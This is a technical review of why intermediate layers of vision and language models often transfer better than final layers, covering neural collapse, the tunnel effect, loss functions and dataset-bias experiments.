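The gain in points grows steadily down the table until the last row, but the gain as a share of errors does not. EuroSAT benefits most by that measure, although it counts as one of the easiest datasets. It also shows that a distant kind of image isn't necessarily difficult, since satellite images look nothing like everyday photographs but are easy to classify with these features.

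Paintings, sketches and doodles make a fairer comparison because they share the same 345 classes. The gain rises from paintings to sketches to doodles on both measures, so the choice of location does seem to matter more when pictures look less like photographs.

The benefit of using earlier blocks varied with the kind of image and the model. On sketches, no location scored better than the feedforward step of the last block in the DINOv2, DINOv3 and AIMv2 models, so earlier blocks added nothing. On paintings, the DINOv3 model gained nothing from any change of location. On doodles, earlier blocks contributed more than half of the gain in all four models. Doodles have hardly any colour or texture, so if earlier blocks help because they represent attributes, those must be attributes of shape.

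### Heavier corruption and longer pretraining

A separate experiment avoids the problem with difficulty because it changes only the images. Odonnat and colleagues trained their probes on clean CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on copies with five kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and snow, at three levels of severity. As the corruption became heavier, the gain from the best location grew and the best depth moved towards the input. These results, averaged over 15 models, are better evidence for an effect of depth than the correlation across datasets, and they agree with what Uselis and Oh found on the same kind of images. However, the experiment tested damage to the pixels, not a change from photographs to drawings.

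The gains were smaller in models that had seen more data during pretraining, the initial training before anyone applies a model to a particular task:

| Family | Pretraining task | Patches processed | Share of errors removed by the best location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | Predict class labels | 0.25 trillion | 15.7% |
| DINOv2 | Give consistent features for different crops of an image | 1.75 trillion | 12.1% |
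| AIMv2 | Predict image patches and text | 3.15 trillion | 10.8% |
| DINOv3 | As DINOv2 | 3.90 trillion | 7.6% |

A model that has processed more images is more likely to have seen something like the test images, so choosing a better location would help it less. Odonnat and colleagues favour this explanation but call their findings observational, since the families also differ in design, pretraining task and data quality. With only four families, other explanations fit equally well. For example, the family with the largest gain is also the only one trained on class labels, which we would expect if training on classes makes the last layers transfer less well.

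DINOv2 and DINOv3 are the most similar pair in design and pretraining task, and the gain from using intermediate layers was smaller for DINOv3. The number of parameters had no significant effect on the gain within any model family. If the explanation based on data is right, the advantage of intermediate layers on drawings or medical images should keep shrinking as pretraining collections include more of these images.

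### Evidence in favour of the late layers

Other studies disagree about which vision models benefit from earlier layers. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) mainly studied language models but also tested image models. According to Odonnat and colleagues, it found that intermediate layers helped in models that predict an image piece by piece, while the final layer remained best in the supervised ViT and DINOv2. Odonnat's group later found gains from earlier layers in both of these families, among others.

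*Perception Encoder* (2025) reports the opposite for a different type of model, trained only to match images and videos with text. The best features for tasks such as answering questions about pictures, tracking objects and estimating depth were in its intermediate layers. Matching a picture with its caption requires a summary of the whole scene, so the last layers may discard details of position that tracking and depth estimation need. Specialisation in training classes can't be the reason, because the model wasn't trained on a list of classes.

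The test data may explain part of the disagreement. Odonnat and colleagues probed a supervised ViT on four datasets and found that earlier layers were most useful on the unfamiliar images. After they fine-tuned the model on each dataset, that advantage disappeared and accuracy rose through to the last layer. Studies will therefore tend to find the last layer best when the test images are close to the model's training data, and the middle layers best when they are distant from it.

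Chest X-rays provide evidence of a different kind. Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, asked whether images from one source can predict which of 44 models will do well on images from elsewhere. They scored each model by

score = 1 − *S*/*A*,

where *S* is the average squared distance between a model's outputs for two scans of the same patient, and *A* is the same average for scans of different patients. If *S* is 0.2 and *A* is 1.0, the score is 0.8. Across the 44 models, the score had a rank correlation of 0.855 with performance on a Vietnamese dataset.

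For 35 of the models, they also computed the score at several layers. The increase from the middle to the last feature layer correlated at 0.70 with performance on the Vietnamese scans, while the early and middle layers' scores alone were uninformative. The models that generalised best developed most of this ability to tell patients apart late in the network. If late layers mainly added quirks of the training data, a large late increase should go with poor generalisation.

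The result does not contradict the layer-by-layer probes, because it compares different models rather than layers within one model. The best of the 44 models might still do better with a classifier on an earlier layer. Calling the score a measure of class information would also be too strong. The paired scans come from the same patient but don't necessarily share a diagnosis, so a model could score well by responding to the patient's build. In one check, outputs for two scans of the same patient were often more similar when the recorded diagnosis had changed than when it had not. All of the images are also chest X-rays, so the shift is much smaller than from photographs to cells.

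### Why language models show the same pattern

Intermediate layers also do best in language models, even though text has no colour, texture or shape. Skean and colleagues tested features from every layer of several language models on 32 tasks, such as sorting texts by topic or grouping similar ones. On nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the final one, by 2 to 16 per cent on average, and the best layer was often close to the middle. The pattern appeared in transformers and in Mamba, which does not use attention.

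Odonnat and colleagues confirmed that intermediate layers can outperform the final output in nine newer language models from the Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 families, using 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. The best layers were 50 to 70 per cent of the way through the model. Probing a normalisation step at 60 per cent depth improved average accuracy by 2.4 points over the final output. In eight of the nine models, depth mattered more than position within the block, the reverse of the result for vision. Average accuracy rose on 21 of the 24 tasks, for example by 8.9 points on the sentiment of Bulgarian shop reviews, and fell by at most 2.7 points on the other three.

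A plausible explanation is that the first and last layers of a language model deal with particular words, because the first layers receive words and the last layers have to predict the next one. That prediction depends partly on whether a review is favourable, but also on grammar and spelling, which are of little use for classifying the review. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes supporting evidence from a study of multilingual models, in which the features of different languages became more similar until about three-quarters of the way through the network and then less similar again. The middle layers seem to represent what a sentence means in a way that depends less on its language.

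Skean and colleagues also measured how widely a layer spreads its features for the words of a text. If *pᵢ* is the share of the total spread that lies along direction *i*, the measure is the entropy

*S* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*.

Ten directions with equal spread give an entropy of ln 10 = 2.30. If one direction has 91 per cent of the spread and nine others have 1 per cent each, the entropy is only 0.50. In models that predict the next word, the entropy dipped sharply in the middle of the network. In BERT, which fills in missing words, it changed much less. Image models that predict the next patch had the same dip as the next-word models, so Skean and colleagues conclude that the pattern depends more on the training task than on whether the data are words or pictures. In the models with the dip, the middle layers compress the input the most, so we shouldn't assume that middle layers do well because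 they preserve more of it.

One possible explanation for both text and images is that the last layers adapt features to the training task, and a new task benefits from features from before that adaptation. In an image classifier, the training task is to separate the classes. On this account, intermediate features transfer better because they are farther from the output, whether they describe stripes, legs or something without a name.

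Intermediate layers can have an advantage without visual attributes, as they do in language models, but attributes may still contribute to transfer in vision. The advantage may also have partly different causes in language and vision, because the last layer of a next-word predictor has the unusual task of identifying one word out of a vocabulary of 100,000 or more. This is a more promising defence of the attribute argument than counting tone, topic and tense as attributes because very different texts can share them. "Attribute" would then mean any reusable feature, and the argument would no longer give a reason to expect nameable visual properties to transfer better than other features.

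The texture dataset in the table above, DTD, allows a rough test of whether intermediate layers do better because they represent attributes better than the last block. Its 47 classes are themselves attributes, such as striped, dotted and cracked, so if this explanation were right, DTD should show one of the largest gains. The standard probe on the last block was already right 80 per cent of the time, and probing at the best location added 1.5 points, the third-smallest gain in the table. This is evidence against the idea that the last block has lost the attributes, but because DTD consists of photographs, the result doesn't show whether a probe could still detect "striped" in a drawing.

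## How training removes information from the last layers

A common explanation for the advantage of earlier layers is compression. As a network learns to separate its training classes, its last layers discard information that isn't needed to tell those classes apart, including information that a new task might need.

### What a later layer can add

Uselis and Oh write a network as a chain of functions, each of which takes the previous layer's output as its only input. If two images produce the same numbers at one layer, they therefore produce the same numbers at every later layer. The general rule is the data-processing inequality,

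I(*Y*; *r*ₗ₊₁) ≤ I(*Y*; *r*ₗ),

where *r*ₗ is the output of layer *l*, *Y* is any property of the image, and I is the number of bits that the output reveals about the property. Residual connections are no exception, because everything they carry is already in the previous layer's output.

A later layer can still be more useful because it can make information easier to read. Suppose a layer outputs the brightness of the left and right halves of a small patch, with 0 for dark and 1 for light. All four combinations are equally common, and the class is "edge" if the halves differ. The next layer outputs |left − right|.

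| Property | Best linear classifier, earlier layer | Best linear classifier, later layer | Bits, earlier layer | Bits, later layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patch is an edge | 75% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| The left half is light | 100% | 50% | 1 | 0 |

A linear classifier on the earlier layer can identify "edge" correctly for at most three of the four combinations of light and dark halves, although the layer contains all the information needed. The class is easy to read from the later layer, but that layer doesn't contain enough information to recover which half was light.

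The rule applies to a layer's complete output. Many probes average the output over all positions, which in an early layer can lose information that a later layer would have kept, such as whether the eyes are above the mouth. Training also often shrinks the difference between two outputs until a classifier trained on a limited number of images can no longer use it, but it rarely makes the outputs exactly equal.

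### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of convolutional network on seven datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. They continued training long after the networks had classified nearly all the training images correctly, and they used no augmentation (random crops, flips and similar changes to the training images). The last feature layer moved towards a simple arrangement:

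- The features of all training images in a class shrink onto their mean.
- The class means become equally far from the overall mean and from one another. With *C* classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(*C* − 1), which gives 180 degrees for two classes, 120 for three and 96 for ten.
- The classifier's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The classifier ends up choosing the class with the nearest mean.

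The usual training loss, cross-entropy, helps explain why differences within a class shrink. It is a convex function of the last layer's features, so the average loss over a class's images is never lower than the loss at their mean features. If the classifier stays fixed, replacing each horse image's features with the average for all horse images cannot raise the average loss and usually lowers it. The loss never quite reaches zero, so training continues to favor smaller differences after the network has stopped making mistakes.

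Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measure collapse with the ratio

within-class variance / between-class variance.

The numerator is the average squared distance of images from their class mean, and the denominator is the average squared distance of class means from the overall mean. Suppose a layer has two features, species and colour, and half of the dogs and half of the horses are brown and the rest are white. Dogs have the values (−1, 1) if brown and (−1, −1) if white, and horses have (1, 1) if brown and (1, −1) if white. The class means are (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and the numerator and denominator are both 1, so the ratio is 1. If training shrinks the colour feature to a tenth of its size, the ratio falls to 0.01. At a ratio of 0, a brown dog and a white dog have identical features, so the layer has lost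 the brownness that both classes shared, although the classes are as easy to separate as before.

The choice of ratio matters here because the one Papyan and colleagues use, Tr(Σ_WΣ_B†)/*C*, counts within-class spread only along directions in which the class means differ. Σ_W and Σ_B are the within-class and between-class covariance matrices, and † marks a pseudo-inverse. In the example, this ratio is 0 from the start, so a low value does not prove that a layer has lost colour.

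If every member of a class has an attribute, a linear classifier can still detect that attribute after full collapse, but the distances between classes no longer reflect it. Suppose the classes are dogs, horses, guitars and houses. Full collapse puts all four class means at equal distances from each other, so a dog is as far from a horse as from a guitar. A linear classifier can still find the four-legged animals by accepting dogs and horses, but this arrangement doesn't determine where a giraffe would fall.

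Hui and colleagues consider a network trained to sort the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into animals and objects. In the extreme case where all images, including new ones, collapse onto two points, a classifier for the original ten classes can give only two different answers, so its accuracy is at most 20 per cent.

Real networks stop well short of this. Hui and colleagues found strong collapse on the training images in many settings, but the ratio never became negligible on test images. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that in the original measurements the ratio was about 0.0001 for handwritten digits but above 1 for a reduced ImageNet. Hill and colleagues saw no strong evidence of collapse on Waterbirds or CelebA within a normal training run. Collapse is therefore a doubtful explanation for the large advantage of earlier layers on CelebA, although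 milder compression could still contribute.

### The tunnel effect

Compression can also extend over many layers. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) propose that large image classifiers split into two parts. The lower layers, the "extractor", make the classes linearly separable, and the remaining layers, the "tunnel", compress the extractor's output while adding little accuracy. They trained a linear probe on each layer and placed the start of the tunnel at the first layer whose probe reached 95 per cent of the network's final accuracy on the classes it was trained on.

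| Network | Layers | Training data | Tunnel begins at layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13 | CIFAR-10 | 4 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 |

The boundary is not always sharp. With a threshold of 98 per cent, the tunnel in the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 begins at layer 29 instead of 20.

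Masarczyk and colleagues measured compression by the numerical rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's features vary. They computed it by counting the singular values of the features' covariance matrix that exceed a thousandth of the largest. In the tunnel of the VGG trained on CIFAR-10, the rank fell to about ten, the number of classes, within the first 75 training steps. ResNets kept a higher rank. According to *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), earlier work found that rank falls with depth in vision transformers too.

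To test transfer, Masarczyk and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted probes to ten classes from CIFAR-100. Accuracy usually peaked at the last layer before the tunnel, then fell along with the rank. Both datasets consist of similar small photographs, so what they call out-of-distribution data differs mainly in its classes.

The tunnel grew longer when the network was larger than the task required. Fully connected networks of different depths all built their representations in about the same number of layers, and extra layers only lengthened the tunnel. Training on fewer classes also lengthened it. VGG-19's tunnel began at the same layer whether it was trained on CIFAR-10 or on CINIC-10, which also has ten classes but many more images.

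Resetting the tunnel's weights to their starting values badly damaged accuracy, so the tunnel learns something. But shorter networks trained from scratch did about as well as the full ones, provided they were at least as long as the extractor. *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026) builds on this by using early signs of collapse to shrink image classifiers during training, with comparable performance.

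### Class count, augmentation and resolution

All of these networks trained on images of 32 by 32 pixels, mostly with few classes. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested whether the effect is general. They trained 64 networks, mostly on 100 ImageNet classes, and fitted 8,604 probes to the networks' own classes and to other datasets, such as flowers, aircraft and ImageNet-R. For each new dataset they calculated

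*r* = 100 × (accuracy at the last feature layer) / (accuracy at the best layer).

If the best layer reaches 60 per cent and the last reaches 45, *r* is 75. Averaged over the new datasets, 39 of the 64 networks had a strong tunnel (*r* below 80), while 4 had practically none (95 or more). These counts depend on the mix of networks, which included many trained on small images or without augmentation. The paired comparisons are more informative:

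| Change to the network or its training | Average *r* before | Average *r* after |
|---|---|---|
| Add random crops and flips | 64.3 | 78.4 |
| Deepen a VGG from 11 to 17 layers | 89.2 | 69.4 |
| Remove two early pooling steps (32-pixel images) | 64.9 | 84.4 |

The number of classes had the largest effect on *r* in an analysis of all the variables together. Networks trained on 100 classes had a much weaker tunnel than those trained on 10, with 10,000 training images in every case. Increasing the number of images per class had relatively little effect. The dog example would lead us to expect this. If each breed is a separate class, coat colour helps to separate the classes, so training should tend to preserve it.

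Image resolution affected *r* less than the paper's summary suggests. Going from 32 to 64 pixels had no measurable effect, and going to 128 or 224 had a small one. Resolution had a large effect on another measure, the product of accuracy on the training classes and accuracy on the new data (each minus the accuracy of guessing). But that product rises whenever the network gets better overall, even if its last layers discard just as much information.

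Harun and colleagues also give an example in which the 95 per cent rule puts the tunnel in the wrong place. In a VGG trained on 32-pixel images, accuracy on new datasets began to fall at layer 9, but the probe for the training classes did not reach the threshold until layer 14. The layers in between improved the features for the training classes and made them worse for other tasks, so they were not redundant.

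Harun and colleagues disagree with Masarczyk and colleagues about how task-specific the tunnel is. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG on one half of the CIFAR-10 classes and then the other, and swapped the tunnels saved before and after training on the second half. Accuracy on the first half barely changed (92.0 against 92.5 per cent). When Harun and colleagues repeated this with a ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes, accuracy fell from 74.4 to 54.3 per cent. The results may differ because a tunnel trained on only five classes has little to learn that is specific to them.

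Among eight widely used models pretrained on the full 1,000-class ImageNet, most had no tunnel, and only the two ResNet-50s had a weak one. This seems to conflict with Odonnat and colleagues, who found gains from earlier blocks in several large models. Harun and colleagues' threshold for a tunnel explains part of the conflict. A model that scores 80 per cent at its best layer and 76 at its last has an *r* of 95, so they would say it has no tunnel, but that 4-point difference is as large as many of the gains Odonnat and colleagues report.

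Harun and colleagues conclude that the extractor grows with the diversity of the training data until no tunnel remains. They write that the extractor's length is "proportional" to diversity, but their results show only the direction of the effect.

### Losses that separate the classes more

Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, changed the pressure on the last layer directly. They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with nine different losses, then froze the networks and fitted linear classifiers for eight other datasets to the last feature layer. They measured class separation as

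*R*² = 1 − (average distance within classes) / (average distance overall),

with distances based on the cosine of the angle between features. The value is 1 if all images of a class have features that point in the same direction.

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | *R*² | Food | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.35 | 74.6% | 60.3% | 92.0% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.42 | 72.7% | 54.8% | 92.9% |
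| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.64 | 62.0% | 36.7% | 91.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 39.8% | 15.3% | 84.7% |

Of the nine losses, ordinary cross-entropy had the lowest ImageNet accuracy and the most transferable features. Losses that separated the classes more tended to have lower average transfer accuracy (rank correlation −0.93). The drop was especially large on the Cars dataset, presumably because the differences between two models of convertible fall within a single ImageNet class.

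The losses differ in other respects, but a further test varied only the temperature of the cosine softmax. When the temperature rose from 0.05 to 0.08, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 77.6 per cent, class separation (*R*²) rose from 0.63 to 0.77, and accuracy on cars fell from 38.6 to 25.7 per cent. This is good evidence that greater class separation can harm transfer even when it does not improve accuracy on the training classes.

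The networks' representations were similar for most of their depth and differed consistently only in the last third. Full fine-tuning, which changes those layers substantially, removed most of the differences in transfer. Transfer averages for the nine losses then ranged from 85.1 to 86.4 per cent.

More class separation did help when the classes stayed the same. When Kornblith and colleagues retrained the ImageNet classifier on 40,000 images that the networks had not trained on, the more separated features did better. The pets dataset fits this pattern. It was the only dataset on which slightly more separation improved transfer, and 25 of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes.

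*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) found a similar pattern within single networks, which have an encoder followed by an extra stage called the projector. In the paper's main version, the projector was more collapsed than the encoder, with a ratio of 0.39 against 2.18. The projector had a lower error on the 100 training classes (12.6 against 15.5 per cent) but a much higher average error on eight other datasets (66.4 against 41.9 per cent).

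### When collapse helps

Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argue that collapse is the reason why a network can learn new classes from a few examples. For two classes with features of variance *V*₁ and *V*₂ and means μ₁ and μ₂, they define

*V* = (*V*₁ + *V*₂) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²).

They prove that if *V* is small for many training classes, it should also be small for new classes drawn from the same distribution of classes. The guarantee is stronger with more training classes and more images in each. A small *V* makes the new classes easy to learn. With *k* new classes and *n* examples of each, a classifier that picks the class with the nearest mean has an expected error of at most 16(*k* − 1)*V*(1 + 1/*n*).

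The review *Neural Collapse* (2022) points out that this bound can be very loose. With five classes, five examples of each and *V* = 0.01, the bound allows an error of 77 per cent, only slightly better than guessing.

Galanti and colleagues trained networks on between 5 and 60 classes and then tested them on new ones. With more training classes, the training classes collapsed less, the new classes became more compact, and few-shot accuracy rose. These results link few-shot accuracy to compact new classes, but they do not show that collapsing the training classes further would help. Five-shot accuracy on miniImageNet rose from 72.4 to 74.7 per cent when training stopped earlier, at the point where accuracy on held-out images of the training classes was highest.

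These findings are compatible with those of Kornblith and colleagues. A network that has learned to ignore differences in pose and lighting among many training animals will probably ignore them for a new animal too, which makes the new class compact. If training keeps compressing the old classes, the network may also ignore the differences that distinguish new classes. Moderate compression would then be best, and *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) cites a 2023 study that found better transfer when pretraining partly prevented collapse.

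Which differences shrink also matters. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) proposes that features learned without labels need to be compact only along the directions that separate classes. Suppose the means of two new classes are 2 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.1 along the line between them and of 1 in each of 100 other directions. *V* is then about 25, which looks very poor, yet a classifier that knows the means makes almost no mistakes. The other 100 directions can still be used for other tasks.

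The guarantee for new classes does not cover new domains. Blood cells do not come from the same distribution of classes as the dogs and sofas in miniImageNet, so compactness for everyday objects is weak evidence of compactness for cells.

### How far compression explains the advantage of earlier layers

Compression is a good explanation when the classes are new and the network trained on few classes, because it keeps information about the old labels and discards other information. It should do much less harm when only the domain changes, because the old labels still apply. Consistent with this, Kornblith and colleagues found that the choice of loss affected accuracy on shifted images of the same classes much less than it affected transfer to new classes. The tiny advantage of earlier layers on ImageNet-R also fits this explanation.

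Collapse can explain why an earlier layer did clearly better on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images, though that result may look like a counterexample. Networks collapse strongly on CIFAR-10, so if blur moves a cat's features close to the mean for dogs, the collapsed layer contains little that a new classifier could use to correct the mistake.

Language models are harder to explain this way, because in next-word predictors the middle layers compress the most and yet often transfer best.

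The same rule would apply to named attributes and to properties without names. Training on species would tend to keep a zebra's stripes, because they distinguish zebras from horses, and remove a dog's colour, because it does little to distinguish dogs from other species. To test whether named attributes survive better than this rule predicts, one could probe for them and for unnamed properties that vary just as much within the classes, before and after the tunnel. The tunnel studies probed for the classes of other datasets, so they don't test this.

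## What identifying an image's dataset shows about where bias sits

The argument for attribute-like features depends on the assumption that class-discriminative features encode more of a dataset's quirks than features for fur, stripes or shape do. One can look for these quirks directly by training a classifier to predict which dataset an image came from. With two datasets, this is the test used to compute the Proxy A-distance. Researchers have trained such classifiers on whole images, on images reduced to one kind of cue, and on the features of single layers.

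### The original test

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) tested whether a classifier could tell which dataset an image came from, a task they called "Name That Dataset". They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 well-known datasets, using simple measurements such as tiny thumbnails and counts of edge patterns. The best version was right for 39 per cent of new images, compared with 8 per cent for guessing.

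Some of the datasets consisted of street scenes and others of single objects, which makes it easier to tell which dataset an image came from. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test with only cars, cropped from images in five datasets, and accuracy was 61 per cent, against 20 for guessing. Among the cars easiest to match to their dataset, those from Caltech-101 were mostly side views, those from ImageNet included many racing cars, and those from LabelMe often stood behind small objects. Viewpoint and body shape are closer to attributes than to edges or class names, so dataset bias can also occur at the attribute level.

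Models trained on one dataset also did much worse on the others. Over six datasets, the average precision for finding pictures with cars (a measure of how well a model ranks them above pictures without cars) was 53.4 per cent on the training dataset and 27.5 per cent on the other five. Each test set counts equally in both averages, so differences in difficulty between test sets can't explain the gap.

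In *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*, Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015) tested how well features from a pretrained AlexNet identify an image's dataset. These features separated 12 datasets much better than older hand-designed ones did. With many training images, the last feature layer did slightly better than the layer below it. This fits the idea that bias is concentrated near the top of a network, but it could also be because the datasets contained different classes, which the last feature layer is good at separating.

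AlexNet's features helped detectors transfer between datasets for some objects but not others. ETH80 contains toys photographed in a laboratory, while MSRCORID contains real objects. When Tommasi and colleagues trained a car detector on ETH80 and tested it on MSRCORID, its average precision was about 25 per cent with older features and 93.5 per cent with AlexNet's. A cow detector trained on ETH80 with AlexNet's features scored 91.9 per cent on ETH80 but only 4.1 per cent on MSRCORID.

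In the other direction, much of the failure came from pictures without cows. A cow detector trained on MSRCORID scored 9.3 per cent on ETH80, but 51.5 per cent when the test pictures without cows were replaced with ones from MSRCORID. The detector could apparently recognise many of ETH80's toy cows but had trouble rejecting its other objects.

### Larger and more varied datasets

A neural network can usually tell which dataset an image comes from, even when the datasets contain many millions of images. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) tested this with YFCC, which contains photographs from Flickr, and with CC and DataComp, which contain captioned images from the web. A network trained on a million images from each dataset correctly identified the source of 84.7 per cent of new images, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers averaged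 45.4 per cent, although they could browse the training images for as long as they liked.

As a check, Liu and He drew three random samples from YFCC and treated them as separate datasets. Accuracy on new images was about 33 per cent, the level expected from guessing among three datasets. The higher accuracy on the real datasets must therefore come from differences that carry over to new images.

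Some of these differences must be simple, because a network with only 7,000 parameters (ResNet-50 has about 25 million) reached 72.4 per cent accuracy. A network that small could hardly recognise many kinds of object.

Liu and He also trained a linear classifier on the frozen features of a masked autoencoder, a model that learns by filling in hidden parts of images. The classifier identified the dataset 76.2 per cent of the time when the autoencoder had trained on ImageNet, and 78.4 per cent when it had trained on the three datasets. The autoencoder used neither class labels nor dataset labels. A network can evidently pick up dataset-specific cues without class-discriminative training, which weakens the premise that such training brings them in.

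Liu and He argue that their dataset classifiers rely partly on the content of the images. Accuracy was still 75.1 per cent when they added strong noise to all the images and 78.1 per cent when they blurred them. A linear probe on the classifiers' features also reached 27.7 per cent accuracy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, compared with 6.7 per cent for a network with random weights and 68.0 per cent for the masked autoencoder. The probe result is weak evidence that the classifiers rely on content, though, since features for edges and textures would also help with ImageNet.

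### Testing one kind of cue at a time

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) tested more directly which cues identify a dataset. They reduced the images from YFCC, CC and DataComp to one kind of information at a time and trained a new classifier on each version. Their classifier for unaltered images scored 82.0 per cent, slightly less than Liu and He's because they trained it for less time.

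| What remains of the image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 82.0% |
| High frequencies (fine texture and sharp edges), in grey | 79.2% |
| Outlines of objects, without their names | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each point from the camera | 73.1% |
| Edges | 71.0% |
| Low frequencies (smooth variation), in grey | 70.4% |
| A map of which object or surface each pixel belongs to | 69.8% |
| A long written description | 66.1% |
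| A one-sentence caption | 63.8% |
| Boxes around objects, with their names | 61.9% |
| The pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| The average colour | 48.5% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 33.3% |

If the argument for attributes is right, shape and texture should carry little dataset bias. Yet Zeng and colleagues found that a classifier could identify an image's dataset more often from outlines or fine texture than from the names and positions of objects. When they cut the images into 16-pixel squares and shuffled them, accuracy was still almost 82 per cent, so small patches of texture were enough. Colour without any spatial arrangement gave the lowest accuracy, but even the average colour, which is only three numbers, beat guessing by 15 percentage points. YFCC's images were much darker than those in the other datasets.

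This doesn't establish that shape is more biased than object class. Outlines also contain information about class, since an outline of a guitar still shows that the object is a guitar, while a set of labelled boxes leaves out most of the picture. Zeng and colleagues measured only how well each version identifies the dataset. A fair comparison would also measure object identification, to see which cue gives the most information about the objects for a given amount of information about the dataset.

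A cue can also help tell two datasets apart when it looks the same in both but is more common in one. Suppose 30 per cent of the images in one dataset show something furry, against 10 per cent in another. A classifier that assigns every furry image to the first dataset and all the rest to the second is right ½(30 + 90) = 60 per cent of the time. A "furry" detector could still work perfectly on both. Many of the differences Zeng and colleagues describe are differences in frequency. For example, YFCC has more outdoor scenes with people, and DataComp has more digital graphics.

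The results in the table are therefore evidence that attribute-like cues carry some dataset bias, but they don't show how badly an attribute detector would do on a new dataset.

### Image size as a hidden cue

*What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) argues that classifiers that identify an image's dataset rely mostly on the image's original size. Shrinking a large photograph to the usual 224 by 224 pixels leaves it sharp, while enlarging a thumbnail to that size blurs it. The datasets contain different mixtures of sizes, so sharpness is a clue to which dataset an image came from.

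In one test, three networks trained to identify an image's dataset classified 1,000 artificial textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp. The networks assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. When the textures were 640 by 640 pixels, a size common in CC, the networks assigned about half to CC. The textures had no recognisable content, so their size must have influenced the result.

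Saleknia and Sabokrou then retrained the networks on altered images:

| Training and test images | Accuracy of the three networks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 84.2 to 86.5% |
| Images shrunk to 112 pixels, then enlarged to 224 | 68.4 to 71.6% |
| Only the difference between the original image and a resized copy | 88.5 to 89.4% |

The last row is the most striking, but the difference images contain some of the original content as well as traces of resizing. To make one, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank an image to 224 pixels, enlarged it to its original size, and subtracted one version from the other. This leaves the fine detail lost in resizing, including the edges of objects and the texture of fur. It also makes the original size more obvious than it is in an ordinary image. The accuracy of 88 to 89 per cent shows how well such detail can identify a dataset, but does not show how much an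 ordinary classifier depends on it.

Shrinking images to 112 pixels has a similar problem, because it removes both real detail and traces of the original size. The drop of 13 to 18 points is good evidence that fine detail matters, but the experiment can't separate the two causes.

Saleknia and Sabokrou used features from DINOv2 to measure differences in content alone, because they expected these features to be less sensitive to image size. They grouped the images into three clusters by similarity, without using the dataset labels, and then matched the clusters to the datasets in the way that gave the highest accuracy, 46.95 per cent. They conclude that the datasets differ far less in content than earlier studies suggested.

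However, a linear probe on the same DINOv2 features identified the dataset 66.91 per cent of the time. Saleknia and Sabokrou attribute the extra accuracy to traces of image processing, which a probe can exploit because it trains on dataset labels. In support, they compared DataComp images with sharpened, enlarged copies of the same images. A probe distinguished originals from copies 76.61 per cent of the time, while clustering did so 50.01 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

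That comparison also shows why a low clustering score is poor evidence that the features lack information. The features contained information that distinguished originals from copies, but clustering did not separate them. It could fail to separate images by content for the same reason.

Suppose two datasets contain equal numbers of indoor and outdoor scenes, but one shows every object from the side and the other from the front. One feature is 5 for outdoor scenes and −5 for indoor ones, and another is 1 for side views and −1 for front views. Grouping the images by setting leaves an average squared distance of 1 from the cluster centres, while grouping them by viewpoint leaves 25. Clustering minimises this distance, so it separates indoor from outdoor scenes and identifies the dataset only half the time. A linear probe can use the viewpoint feature to identify the dataset every time, although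 viewpoint is as much a part of the content as setting is.

Captions are better evidence about content, since a short sentence contains hardly any trace of image size. Zeng and colleagues identified the dataset from captions 63.8 per cent of the time. This suggests that the datasets differ in content considerably more than the 46.95 per cent from clustering implies, and that fine detail accounts for much of the rise from there to about 85 per cent.

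### Which layers contain the domain

Unlike these experiments, *OOD-Probe* (Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz, 2022) compares the whole sequence of layers. It uses linear probes to predict an image's domain from each block of a ResNet-18, for networks trained with 22 methods, most of them designed for domain generalisation. On VLCS, where the domains are four photo collections, this amounts to "Name That Dataset" at every depth.

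On both VLCS and PACS, the domain was easiest to predict from the middle blocks. These blocks can't contain more information about the domain than the earlier blocks that feed them, so they must make it easier to read. Output size probably doesn't explain the result, because the lowest blocks output the most numbers. On rotated handwritten digits, where the domain is the angle of rotation, the domain was easiest to predict from the lowest layers of a smaller network.

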